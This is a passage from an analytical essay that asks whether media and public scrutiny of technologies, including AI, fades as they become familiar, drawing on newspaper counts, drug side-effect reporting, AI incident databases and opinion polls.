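Nisbet and Huge conclude that their data fit Downs's cycle, and attention did rise after a trigger and then decline. But it peaked 22 years after the first article, which fits people tiring of a problem much better than people tiring of a technology.

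Coverage of the Human Genome Project, which they used as a comparison, looks more like a simple decline. The two newspapers ran 324 articles on it in 2000, when rival teams announced that they had nearly finished mapping human genes, and only 80 in 2004. Many scientific and policy questions remained open, but reporters no longer had a race between the teams to cover. Few readers had personal experience of genomics by then, so familiarity probably didn't cause the decline.

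### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, offers a narrower test because researchers counted articles about its risks. *A Longitudinal Study of Newspaper and Wire Service Coverage of Nanotechnology Risks* (Friedman and Egolf, 2011) searched 20 American newspapers, nine British ones and two wire services from 2000 to 2009. It found 367 articles that discussed health or environmental risks, about 6 per cent of those outlets' nanotechnology coverage.

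In the United States, the number of news stories focused on nanotechnology's risks rose from 2001 to a peak in 2006. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Nanotechnology Regulators Make News* (2007) reported 57 such stories in 2006, up from 36 in 2005. Coverage fell in 2007, held steady in 2008 and halved in 2009, when Friedman and Egolf's percentages imply there were about 17 articles. In Britain, coverage rose sharply in 2003 and less in 2004 and 2008.

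The risks that reporters covered also changed. Until about 2004, many articles dealt with runaway technology, such as tiny self-copying robots that would consume everything on the planet and leave "grey goo". This possibility came up in 41 per cent of the British articles over the decade, partly because of Prince Charles's public remarks, and in 9 per cent of the American ones. From 2004, articles focused more on scientific studies, such as research on brain damage in fish, and then on regulation. Reporters were therefore covering better-founded risks by the time the American numbers began to fall.

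In August 2009 two people died and five became seriously ill after working in a Chinese paint factory that used nanoparticles. None of the American newspapers in the study covered it. Friedman and Egolf suggest that editors passed over the story because it was an industrial accident in China involving a technology few readers knew. The Telegraph and Reuters reported it, but it soon disappeared from the news even in Britain.

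The American figures most closely match the predicted curve, but familiarity can hardly have caused the pattern, because surveys showed that most people in both countries still knew little about nanotechnology. Other explanations have better support. An event, a new report or a statement by someone well known prompted more than two-thirds of the American articles, so a year with few of these would bring fewer stories. American newspapers were also cutting staff and pages during the recession. The average American risk article shrank from 1,188 words in 2004 to 554 in 2009, while the British average grew from 899 to 988.

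In Germany, coverage of nanotechnology as a whole peaked earlier. *Risikowahrnehmung beim Thema Nanotechnologie*, a study published by the country's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), found 1,696 articles between 2000 and 2007, with a high of 248 in 2004. Most were about benefits, so the decline after 2004 is weak evidence that scrutiny faded.

### The tech panic cycle

Some writers accept that scrutiny fades and welcome this. The best-known version of this view is *The Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015), by Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. In their account, privacy advocates make exaggerated claims about a new technology, and the media pass these on to politicians and the public. People then find the product useful, and everyone moves on. Castro and McQuinn argue that such fears "routinely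 fail to materialize" and delay useful products. Adam Thierer had already written about such a cycle in *Techno-Panic Cycles and How the Latest Privacy Scare Fits In* (2011), published by Technology Liberation Front.

In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, Grady and Castro (2023) extended the cycle from privacy to technology in general. They called its four stages Trusting Beginnings, Rising Panic, Deflating Fears and Moving On. They placed generative AI in the second stage and advised politicians to wait until the last stage before passing laws aimed directly at it.

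Grady and Castro's history partly supports the idea that scrutiny fades as a technology becomes familiar. Newspapers blamed novels for suicides and jazz for murder, and a physician in Heidelberg blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. Few people would defend those claims now. But the fears did not peak when the inventions were new. Grady and Castro date the "height of hysteria" about books to 1863–1897, some four centuries after Gutenberg, when cheap novels were reaching a mass public. Edison invented the phonograph in 1877, but the panic about recorded music peaked in the 1920s. This timing is closer to Orben's view that concern grows as a technology spreads.

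Some of the fears also ended in a settlement. In 1942 the American musicians' union, worried about lost work, banned its members from making recordings, and it later agreed to wind down the ban in return for royalties. Grady and Castro concede that some past concerns were legitimate and that society and markets often adapted to reduce the risks. If an alarm helps bring about the remedy, the absence of harm does not show that the alarm was exaggerated.

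A more serious problem is that the examples chosen are mostly panics that ended without a disaster. ITIF's *When Should We Hit the Panic Button on Privacy Concerns?* (2015) lists examples from the Kodak camera of 1888 to commercial drones, and Grady and Castro's three main cases are books, recorded sound and film. Asbestos, leaded petrol and tobacco are missing. British factory inspectors reported the harm done by asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last main type until 1999. Baumgartner and Jones describe how tobacco was glamorised before it was criticised.

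Leaded petrol is the most awkward case for the theory that scrutiny fades with familiarity, because for forty years it seemed to fit. In 1924 several workers died while making the lead additive, newspapers covered the deaths, and some cities and states stopped sales. A federal committee then found no good grounds for a ban. Sales resumed in 1926, and most people lost interest. Also in 1924, one headline blamed jazz for a large number of suicides. By 1930 a graph of the two fears would have shown much the same curve for both, and nobody could have told from it which fear was justified. American regulators began to take the lead out of petrol only in the 1970s.

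A list of only asbestos, lead and tobacco would be just as biased in the other direction. A fairer test would take every technology that newspapers raised alarms about in a particular year, before anyone knew the outcomes, and track what happened to each. Without such a test, nobody can say what proportion of alarms prove exaggerated. Politicians would also struggle to follow the advice to wait for the last stage, because a lull in public concern doesn't prove that the danger has gone.

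Concern about radio-frequency identification (RFID), one of ITIF's own examples, faded before the tagging of individual items became widespread, so the decline in concern doesn't show that critics were wrong. RFID uses small tags that a scanner can read at a distance, and critics feared that shops would use them to track customers. *The Sky is Not Falling* (Castro, 2015), a presentation of the 2015 report, charts articles about RFID and privacy in two-year steps from 2000 to 2015. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Radio-Frequency Identification*, the protests may have slowed the use of tags in shops before dying down. Tagging individual items provoked boycotts in the early 2000s. It is only now becoming widespread, and it gets a small fraction of the attention it got as a pilot project.

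### Waves are commoner than decline

In most of these cases, scrutiny came in waves or arrived late, and it peaked long after the technology was introduced. Cars drew intense criticism in the 1920s, the 1960s and 2000. Scrutiny of genetically modified crops had a small early peak and a much larger one thirteen years later. People were enthusiastic about nuclear power, pesticides and tobacco at first, and most of the criticism came decades later. American coverage of nanotechnology's risks and the protests over RFID come closest to a simple decline, and both began to decline before most people had knowingly used the technology.

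These cases are few and mostly American, and they leave out technologies that never attracted scrutiny, because researchers tend to study technologies that caused a controversy. Even so, they count against the idea that scrutiny is highest at the start and then wears off. They support a weaker but still worrying claim, that scrutiny can lapse for decades while a technology is in wide use. The lull lasted about thirty years for cars and about forty for leaded petrol.

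When scrutiny returned, someone had usually found evidence that manufacturers or regulators were to blame, and had the means to publicise it. Nader had a book, and then the publicity from a scandal that General Motors brought on itself. Bohlen had a laboratory result, a coalition and a well-chosen reporter. Opponents of nuclear power and pesticides got decisions moved from agencies friendly to industry into political settings where more people could take part and more journalists were watching.

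Coverage depended less on the amount of harm than one might expect. When the StarLink story broke, nobody had shown that the corn had made anyone ill, yet it led to the most intense coverage that modified crops had ever received in the two newspapers. No campaign in the United States took up the deaths in the Chinese paint factory, and the American papers in Friedman and Egolf's study did not report them.

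## Do reports of harm fall even when the harm does not?

A count of nanotechnology deaths based on those American newspapers would have missed the two in the Chinese paint factory. Counts of AI harms have a similar weakness because they come mostly from news stories. When such a count falls, just as many people may be getting hurt while the news reports fewer of their injuries, as we would expect if the decay claim were true.

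Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three quantities that a raw count mixes together. The count is their product:

reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting propensity

The harm rate is the number of harms per unit of exposure, or use. Reporting propensity is the chance that somebody publicly reports a harm. Suppose a driverless taxi company grows from one million trips a year to ten million, while its cars become twice as safe and reporters lose interest.

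| | Early year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | 1 million | 10 million |
| Harms per million trips | 20 | 10 |
| Total harms | 20 | 100 |
| Share reported | 50% | 5% |
| Reports | 10 | 5 |

Harm has risen fivefold while reports have halved. The company could truthfully say that each trip is twice as safe, but someone who saw only the reports would wrongly conclude that fewer people were getting hurt.

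These figures are imaginary, but real reporting rates can be that low. Mengesha and colleagues cite research from the US Federal Trade Commission, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, which suggests that only about 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau.

Publicity can also change how likely people are to report harm. Drug and Device Law Blog's *adverse event reporting by numbers* (2008) describes a journal article on the effect of bad publicity about a drug, such as a public warning that some patients should not take it. Before the publicity, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received reports of 14.8 per cent of hospital admissions for the side effect. Afterwards it received reports of 35 per cent. Reports would therefore have risen 2.4-fold even if the number of admissions had stayed the same. Researchers have argued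 for some forty years about whether reporting declines again as a drug becomes familiar.

### The Weber effect

Once a drug is on sale, doctors, patients and manufacturers send regulators reports of suspected side effects. In 1984 J. C. P. Weber found that these reports for seven anti-inflammatory painkillers in Britain peaked in the second year after approval and then declined. *Relevance of the Weber effect in contemporary pharmacovigilance of oncology drugs* (Arora, Jalali and Vohora, 2017) says that textbooks and research articles still cite this "Weber effect". If it holds generally, an older drug can look safer than a new one because people report its side effects less often. According to Fierce Pharma's *Contrary to popular belief, side-effect reports on new meds*, this is why people thought the FDA's reports could not be used to compare older and newer drugs.

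Weber's finding is weaker evidence of fading vigilance than it sounds. *The Weber Effect* (Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues, 2014) quotes his explanation that people reported fewer mild or trivial reactions, while reports of serious ones, such as perforated ulcers, stayed fairly constant. It also notes that Britain's Black Triangle guidelines at the time told prescribers to pay special attention to side effects during a drug's first two years. Reports may therefore have peaked in the second year because doctors were following instructions, not because they later lost interest. Japan also concentrates monitoring at the start. According to *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan*, company representatives visit health professionals every two to four weeks during a new drug's first six months.

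Later studies differ on how common the Weber effect is. A 2004 study found it in American reports on the same class of painkillers. *Adverse event reporting with selective serotonin-reuptake inhibitors* found it for the antidepressant fluvoxamine but not for fluoxetine, paroxetine or sertraline. Reports on fluoxetine peaked in its third year and again in its tenth and twelfth. The study suggested that reports peak a year or two after regulators approve a drug for a new use, so reports can rise again even for a familiar drug. *Diverging Safety Signals* found the effect for one of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy, a rare muscle disease.

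Hoffman and colleagues ran a much larger test, on 62 drugs that the FDA approved between 2006 and 2010. They counted 334,984 reports over up to four years per drug. On average, reports rose for about nine months and then stayed fairly steady. They had enough data on 42 of the drugs to test for a decline between the end of the second year and the end of the fourth. Reports fell significantly for only six of these drugs and rose significantly for 14.

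The study's only funder was AdverseEvents, a health-data company that employed four of the five authors, and all five declared a stock-related interest in it. On the day of publication, the company announced that the study "debunks" the Weber effect (AdverseEvents, 2014). The company analyses side-effect reports, so it benefits if customers trust them. But the data are public, and Arora and colleagues, two of whom worked for a different company, also found no true Weber pattern in 15 drugs, almost all of them cancer treatments. A bigger concern is that Hoffman and colleagues included only drugs with at least 1,000 reports, so a drug whose reports fell off early was less likely to qualify.

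They also had no data on how many patients took each drug. If a drug's use keeps growing while its reports stay level, reports per patient are falling. Arora and colleagues could use sales figures to estimate this for seven of their drugs. Reports per thousand units sold fell in the second year for five of the seven. For the lung-cancer drug pemetrexed, total reports rose in the second year, but reports per unit sold fell and kept falling through the fifth year.

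This pattern is closer to what the decay claim predicts, since reporting was most intense at the start. It isn't the Weber effect, which would produce a peak in the second year. But the harm rate may have fallen too, for example because doctors learned which patients tolerated the drug. Dividing reports by sales adjusts for exposure, but it can't separate a change in the harm rate from a change in the share of harms that get reported.

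Even experts describe this evidence inconsistently. *Identifying patterns of adverse event reporting* (McAdams, Governale and colleagues, 2008) studied four blood-pressure drugs. Hoffman and colleagues cite it as evidence against the Weber effect, while Arora and colleagues say its reporting rates roughly followed Weber's pattern. Some researchers use the term "Weber effect" very loosely. *Computational pharmacovigilance of tranexamic acid* found a "typical Weber effect pattern" in reports on a drug that reduces bleeding, although the reports peaked in 2019, 15 years after the data began.

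Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the effect has faded because the United States improved its reporting system. The FDA set up a new database in 1997 and a drug safety board in 2005. A 2007 law gave the agency more resources and enforcement powers, and from 2008 drug advertisements had to tell patients how to report side effects. Most of the reports in the database come from manufacturers, which are legally required to pass them on even after doctors and journalists have lost interest.

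German data suggest that the number of reports can change for reasons other than harm. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions* found that reports on drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder increased between 2017 and 2018, probably because companies had to start forwarding non-serious cases. Reports fell between 2021 and 2022, possibly because people were busy reporting reactions to COVID-19 vaccines. If so, attention still affected reporting, though legal duties made it matter less.

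Better reporting duties are therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the difference between 1984 and today. The studies cover different drugs as well as different periods. Hoffman and colleagues also found the same plateau when they counted only reports from health professionals, who mostly report voluntarily. Total reports in the database also rose between 2014 and 2022 and then fell until 2024, according to *Reported safety events from ultrasound enhancing agents*, so a recent decline for one drug may have little to do with that drug.

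### How a harm gets into an AI database

Most AI systems have no comparable reporting duty. The best-known records of AI harms are two incident databases, which are public catalogues of harms and near-harms. Volunteers contribute material to the AI Incident Database, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news stories automatically.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and an entry in one of these databases. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system was involved, and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach a person who will report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

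The losses compound, so a modest disadvantage at each filter can make a common harm look rare. If 90 per cent of one kind of harm gets through each of six filters, 53 per cent of it reaches the database. If only half of another kind gets through each time, less than 2 per cent does.

Novel and dramatic events are the most likely to be reported, according to Mengesha and colleagues, especially when AI is obviously involved and the victim speaks English and is willing to complain publicly. One of their examples is a fatal driverless-car crash that a regulator investigates. At the other extreme, they imagine a credit-scoring system in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. Nobody can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system before anyone identifies the pattern.

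When a type of harm stops being novel, it loses one of the qualities that got it into the databases. But familiarity can help harms get through the second filter. A judge who has heard about chatbots inventing court cases is more likely to check a suspicious citation, and a bank that has dealt with one cloned voice may recognise the next. Familiarity could therefore make a harm either more or less likely to be reported.

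The databases' methods also affect how many incidents they count. When Mengesha and colleagues described the AI Incident Database, it had received 5,866 submissions, 84 per cent of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors come across incidents by reading the news, so the count depends on the interest of both editors and a small group of volunteers. The OECD monitor groups articles about the same event only if they appear within a four-day window, so a story that stays in the news for weeks may be counted as several incidents. If stories stay in the news for less time, the monitor's count could fall even if every harm is still reported.

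### News reports and mandatory crash records

California requires companies that test driverless cars to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI Incident Database with these collision reports, which don't depend on the news. The database sample contained 75 incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, with 565 reports about them.

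The two monthly series hardly moved together. Their correlation was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for a delay in news coverage raised it only to 0.199, at two months, which was still not statistically significant.

Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to the number of incidents and whether it was rising. The phases matched in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.062, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

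This is not strong evidence that news-based counts are useless for tracking crashes, because the two records cover different things and could easily fail to match even if both were accurate. The California record covers one state, while the incident database includes events elsewhere. The database also includes Tesla cars whose drivers were supposed to be supervising them, and one of its 75 entries concerns allegations that Tesla misrepresented its software. Abraham and colleagues excluded Tesla incidents and those outside California when they later showed how experts might interpret the database, but they do not report a correlation for the narrower set.

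Some of the disagreement about phases was also unavoidable. The incident database had no incidents in 54 per cent of the months, and Abraham and colleagues gave such months a separate phase. California had at least one collision every month, so its record could never be in that phase. The two records therefore had to disagree in more than half the months, whatever the trends were.

The dates are also inconsistent. Abraham and colleagues say that the two series overlap for 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but that period is only 74 months. If the other 11 months came after February 2025, when the news series ends, the comparison would have matched real collisions with months that had no news data, making the agreement between the series look worse than it was.

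The two records can still differ widely, as they did after a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian in October 2023 and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise suspended its operations, and its collisions in the California record dropped from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the news-based incident database, incidents rose slightly over the next six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a spike in coverage. The rise was only about two incidents and could be chance, but the database clearly did not reflect the drop in collisions.

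Abraham and colleagues also report a pattern that resembles fading attention. After the deaths of a Tesla driver in 2016 and Elaine Herzberg in 2018, the database entered the "rapid expansion" phase, then returned to its baseline within 6 to 12 months. When they compared the six months before and after each of 17 events, including both deaths, they found no statistically significant changes. Recorded incidents fell after Herzberg's death, but Uber had suspended testing within nine days, which reduced exposure whether or not interest also faded.

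Incident counts are also a poor measure of how much attention each incident gets. A crash counts as one incident whether it gets one article or a hundred, and whether the press covers it for a week or for years.

Comparing incidents with miles driven doesn't settle the question. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database recorded 39 incidents and cars drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California. That gives a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles, though some of the incidents happened outside the state. The rate fell slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Even a clear decline could mean either that the cars had become safer or that reporters had become less interested.

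The share of crashes in mandatory collision reports that also appear in the news would be a better test. If that share fell from year to year for Californian crashes of similar severity and fault, the press would have become less likely to report a given crash. Abraham and colleagues had both sets of records but did not calculate this share. A weak correlation doesn't show such a decline, because the press might choose crashes erratically every year without covering a smaller share of them over time.

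The law keeps the likelihood that a crash appears in federal records fairly stable. From these records, Mengesha and colleagues count 537 reported crashes involving automated driving systems in the United States in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that these vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Reported crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, even though the number of reported crashes almost doubled.

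Mengesha and colleagues estimated the 2025 mileage by scaling up Waymo's published totals, using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry, 49 and 68 per cent. With the higher share, the total mileage would be smaller and the rate would be about 7.5, still lower than in 2024. The regulator warns that a single crash can generate several reports, but that would distort the trend only if duplicates became more or less common. So these cars did more harm in total while becoming safer per mile, as in the taxi example. But the number of reports rose, because companies had to file them.

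### Deepfakes, chatbots and wrongful arrests

Nobody is required to report deepfakes, which are AI-generated fake images, video or audio, and there is no measure of exposure, such as mileage, to compare reports with. Abraham and colleagues found 296 deepfake incidents in the same database between March 2017 and September 2025. Incidents averaged less than one every three months until February 2022 and about 6.5 a month from then on. The rate was highest from February to September 2025, at 13.2 a month. Deepfakes were no longer new by then, so these figures are evidence against a general rule that reports fall as a harm becomes familiar.

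They don't show whether deepfakes became more harmful relative to their use, because the measure of exposure is weak. Abraham and colleagues used stars, which are bookmarks that users give to projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They added up the stars for eight deepfake tools, halving each star's weight every 24 months.

But someone can star a tool without using it, or use it to make thousands of images without starring it. The measure also leaves out commercial apps. And because stars are a sign of interest, dividing incidents by stars partly divides one kind of attention by another.

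This weakness affects the result because the star index grew so much that, by the adjusted measure, risk in 2025 was close to its average for the whole period, even though incidents were at their peak. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had returned to normal or the index had grown faster than the incidents. They also tried to correct for publicity using Google searches for "deepfake". Months with more searches tended to have more incidents, but the relationship wasn't statistically significant. Some of the increase after 2022 may have come from volunteers looking harder for deepfakes while generative AI was in the news.

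Reports about chatbots and self-harm also seem to have grown faster than the harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of conversations in the United States in which a user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. Their estimate rose about 70 per cent, from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Conversations in which users sought such support tripled over the same period, so the share in which the chatbot responded in these ways fell.

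Over the same period, matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two to 12. Some of the later entries were safety tests or general warnings, but those about individual people still rose from two to six. People therefore appear to have become more likely to report this harm while chatbots were becoming more familiar. Lawsuits over several deaths probably contributed by drawing attention to a harm that had mostly stayed private.

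The estimates of harm are rough. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot and took the failure rate from conversations that OpenAI considered especially challenging. The estimates also count bad responses, while most of the individual cases in the database involve people who came to harm. The comparison suggests that reporting became more likely, but it can't show by how much.

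Mengesha and colleagues decline to say whether wrongful arrests based on facial recognition are growing faster or slower than use of the technology. The American Civil Liberties Union documented two such arrests a year from 2022 to 2024. Police use of the technology was probably spreading, and searches on one commercial system had reportedly doubled in a year. If wrongful arrests rose in step with use, a shrinking share of them became public. If the software or police practice improved, that share could have stayed the same.

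## Has scrutiny of AI faded, or moved between risks?

Wrongful arrests and driverless car crashes make up a small part of AI news, which has grown enormously since 2022. As the total grows, a single risk's share can fall even if the number of stories about it doesn't, so we need to look at total coverage first.

### Coverage since ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media’s Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) draws on 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published on 18 popular English-language news sites in the six months before and the six months after the launch. Coverage rose tenfold, and journalists linked AI more closely with dangers and risks, so scrutiny seems to have risen along with attention.

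The true increase may have been smaller, because the articles came from Google searches, which may favour recent pages. An earlier wave of AI coverage had peaked in 2018 and then declined, according to a study of British and American outlets cited by Ryazanov and colleagues. Anyone who looked at those figures just before ChatGPT appeared might have concluded that the press was getting used to AI.

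Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues (2025) cover a longer period in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a joint report of the European Commission and the European Parliament. They found 293,729 articles on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other material) in mainstream online media worldwide between January 2022 and July 2025. The monthly count was below 1,000 throughout 2022 and had risen about twelvefold by June 2023. Coverage peaked in January 2024 and had nearly halved by March 2025. If that fall is measured from the peak, coverage was still at least six times its 2022 level.

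This drop fits the decay claim, but the search terms could also explain it. An article counted only if a phrase such as "generative AI" or "large language model" appeared in its title or roughly its first 300 characters. The search terms did not include "ChatGPT" or, in English, plain "artificial intelligence". A reporter who introduced the technology as "generative AI" in 2023 might by 2025 have written just "AI" or named a product, expecting readers to understand. The count would then fall even if the press published just as many stories about the technology.

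The total also measures attention, not scrutiny. A machine classifier rated fewer than 30 per cent of the mainstream articles as negative, and positive articles were the largest group throughout. A fall of nearly half could therefore be mostly a drop in admiring stories about start-ups and new products, and the total doesn't show how the number of critical articles changed.

### Reports of harm

The AI Incident Database comes closer to measuring scrutiny, because a story enters it only if somebody alleges a harm or near-harm. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) gives its totals as 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, citing the AI Index, an annual report by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The 2024 total was a record, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025), and the 2025 total was 55 per cent higher.

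These totals aren't final, because the database keeps updating its figures for past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) reported for TIME that Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, attributes the increase partly to greater media scrutiny. This added scrutiny makes the totals a less reliable measure of harm, but it is evidence that scrutiny hasn't faded, at least in volume.

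The OECD's automated monitor has higher counts, adding about 330 incident reports a month in 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. The monthly count reached 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326, according to ComplexDiscovery, a site that covers legal technology.

More recent growth is harder to interpret. The OECD listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards on 10 November 2026 and about 19,533 on 1 December, an increase of roughly 28 a day, or about twice the pace of January. But the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that language models took over sorting stories in November 2024, and that the organisation is reprocessing older records with the new method. Some of the 600 additions may therefore be old cases.

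Many entries also don't describe harm. On 1 December the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed as hazards a former OpenAI researcher's warning that AI could wipe out up to $500 trillion in asset values, a credit-rating agency's stress test, and a plan to put a data centre in orbit. One entry combined cyberattacks on the Canadian government with a British test in which AI models broke into a simulated network, and another that day covered the Canadian attacks alone.

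The monitor is more useful for comparing reports of harm with other AI news. According to its home page, incidents have "gone down as a share of all AI news", even though they seem to be getting more attention. In a conference talk in January, the OECD (2026) described the rate as stable. The two statements may refer to different periods, but neither suggests that reports of harm have grown faster than AI news as a whole.

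Only between 1 and 3 per cent of AI news events count as harmful or potentially harmful. The OECD describes screening about 1,000 AI-related news events a day and finding around ten incidents or hazards, although the same document elsewhere gives an average of 30. Readers may now see more reports of harm than in 2022, alongside even more stories about products, investment and politics. A stock-market boom could lower the share even if news organisations did not cut their reporting on harm.

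### Public concern

The polling organisation Pew Research Center (2026) has asked US adults six times how they feel about the increased use of AI in daily life.

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
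| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the increase came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when news coverage was also rising fastest. The first survey worded the question differently, but the second produced nearly the same result, so the change in wording can't explain the jump. Since 2023, the share of people more concerned than excited has changed by at most two percentage points.

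AI became much more familiar during those three years. The share of American adults who report using ChatGPT has more than doubled since 2023, according to Pew Research Center, and by February 2026 about a quarter of adults used a chatbot every day. If familiarity greatly reduced concern, the national figure should have fallen, unless something else was pushing it up. Worry about work may have done so. The share of adults who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 per cent in August 2024 to 71 per cent by June 2026.

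National averages can hide opposite trends. Daily chatbot users may have become calmer while the half of adults who don't use chatbots became more worried. Also, the question measures how people feel about AI once a pollster raises the subject, not how much it is on their minds otherwise. Americans may worry about AI as they did about pollution in the late 1970s, when strong concern showed up mainly if pollsters asked about it directly.

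### Looking for a panic in the Netherlands

A study that follows the same people can show more about how concern develops. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (2025), Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT set off a moral panic, a burst of intense, mostly negative public debate that exaggerates a threat. The study covers 2023, the year in which Grady and Castro placed generative AI in the "Rising Panic" stage of their cycle.

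Dubèl and colleagues surveyed a panel of Dutch adults in several waves until the autumn of 2023. The panel began with 2,216 people, of whom 1,128 took part in the last wave and 750 remained after quality checks. Participants who had heard of ChatGPT used seven-point scales to rate how much it would affect society and whether it would make society better or worse. The researchers also collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT that Dutch news outlets published between January and October. They used a language model to rate each sentence mentioning ChatGPT as positive, neutral or negative towards it.

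Finally, they estimated how much of this coverage each person had seen. For each outlet, they multiplied the number of days a week the person used it by the number of ChatGPT articles it had published in the four weeks before the survey wave, then added up the results.

None of the signs of a panic appeared. Coverage rose and then fell, ending slightly lower. The share of negative sentences fell and the share of neutral ones rose, but average sentiment showed no clear trend. Over the year, people came to expect ChatGPT to have a somewhat smaller and slightly better effect on society.

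News coverage helped people find out that ChatGPT existed. Among people who hadn't heard of it, the study's model predicted that 54 per cent of those with high exposure to the coverage would learn of it by the next survey wave, compared with 45 per cent of those with low exposure. But seeing more negative coverage did not make people significantly more negative about ChatGPT's effect on society.

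This study fits the decay claim better than any other evidence on AI. A product became well known, and within months the press wrote a little less about it and the public expected less of it. But the study covers only one product in one country over ten months. It also has no news articles from December 2022, when ChatGPT was newest, so it may have missed part of the first surge. And a sentence can be neutral towards ChatGPT while reporting something alarming, such as students using it to cheat.

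The Dutch and American results don't necessarily conflict, because people can become less impressed by a chatbot while remaining uneasy about AI in general, especially if they are worried about jobs.

### Which risks gained and lost share

Scrutiny of particular risks may have faded even if total scrutiny has grown. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media (such as deepfakes), child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It then tracked each theme's share of coverage. Some shares increased, some rose and fell, and some declined.

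According to a press summary of the study, reported incidents rose from 92 a month in 2022 to 324 a month in 2025, while the share involving self-driving cars fell from nearly 18 per cent to below 8 per cent. Multiplying the totals by these shares suggests that the number of reports about self-driving cars probably rose even as their share fell, from about 17 a month to perhaps as many as 26.

The calculation assumes that the percentages and the monthly averages refer to the same two years, which is uncertain. It leaves some room for error, because with 324 reports a month, the share would have had to drop to about 5 per cent before the volume fell below 17. The change of method in November 2024 is a bigger concern, because sorting stories differently could alter both the total and the shares.

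If news reports rose by about half over three years, the proportion of crashes that reached the news may still have fallen. In the federal records that Mengesha and colleagues used, reported crashes of automated vehicles in the United States almost doubled between 2024 and 2025 alone. But the OECD's news figures are worldwide, and many crashes in the federal records were probably too minor for any newspaper to cover.

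The AI Incident Database shows a similar change in the types of incidents reported. According to Booth, autonomous vehicles, face recognition and content moderation were among the most common systems in the database before 2023. Since then, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered all three combined. Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT, and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to sort incidents by type of harm. Booth writes that its results showed an eightfold increase since 2022 in reports of malicious use, mostly scams and disinformation, and a rise in reports about people's interactions with AI, including delusions linked to chatbots.

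The eightfold figure probably overstates the growth. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) notes that a data collection problem reduced the number of reports the database took in during 2022, so any comparison with that year starts from an artificially low base.

Reports of misinformation and of discrimination fell in number in 2025, even though the database as a whole grew. A fall in number is stronger evidence of fading scrutiny than a fall in share, but the fall in misinformation reports may reflect how the tool classifies incidents. It puts disinformation, which people spread deliberately, under malicious use, so incidents would have moved to that category if more of the false material in the news came from people who meant to deceive. The fall in discrimination reports has no such obvious explanation, although the tool had not been fully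 validated.

Attention also moved between risks before ChatGPT. Chen and colleagues, three business students, used software to group the database's reports by subject. In 2015 and 2016 the reports were mainly about racism and sexism in search algorithms, though robots and self-driving cars also stood out. Coverage of robot accidents then dropped sharply, and by 2019 reports focused on systems with wider social effects, such as predictive policing. In 2023 reports about ChatGPT and other generative AI surged.

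Self-driving cars formed a distinct cluster in every period the students examined, from the first years of regular reporting to 2024, which suggests that familiarity alone does not end coverage. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database (2026) still found deepfake scams prominent and added a new group of incidents involving AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

### Face recognition

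Face recognition's share of AI coverage has fallen, although a false match can still put an innocent person in jail. This makes it a useful test of whether reporters lost interest in such cases or other AI harms became more numerous.

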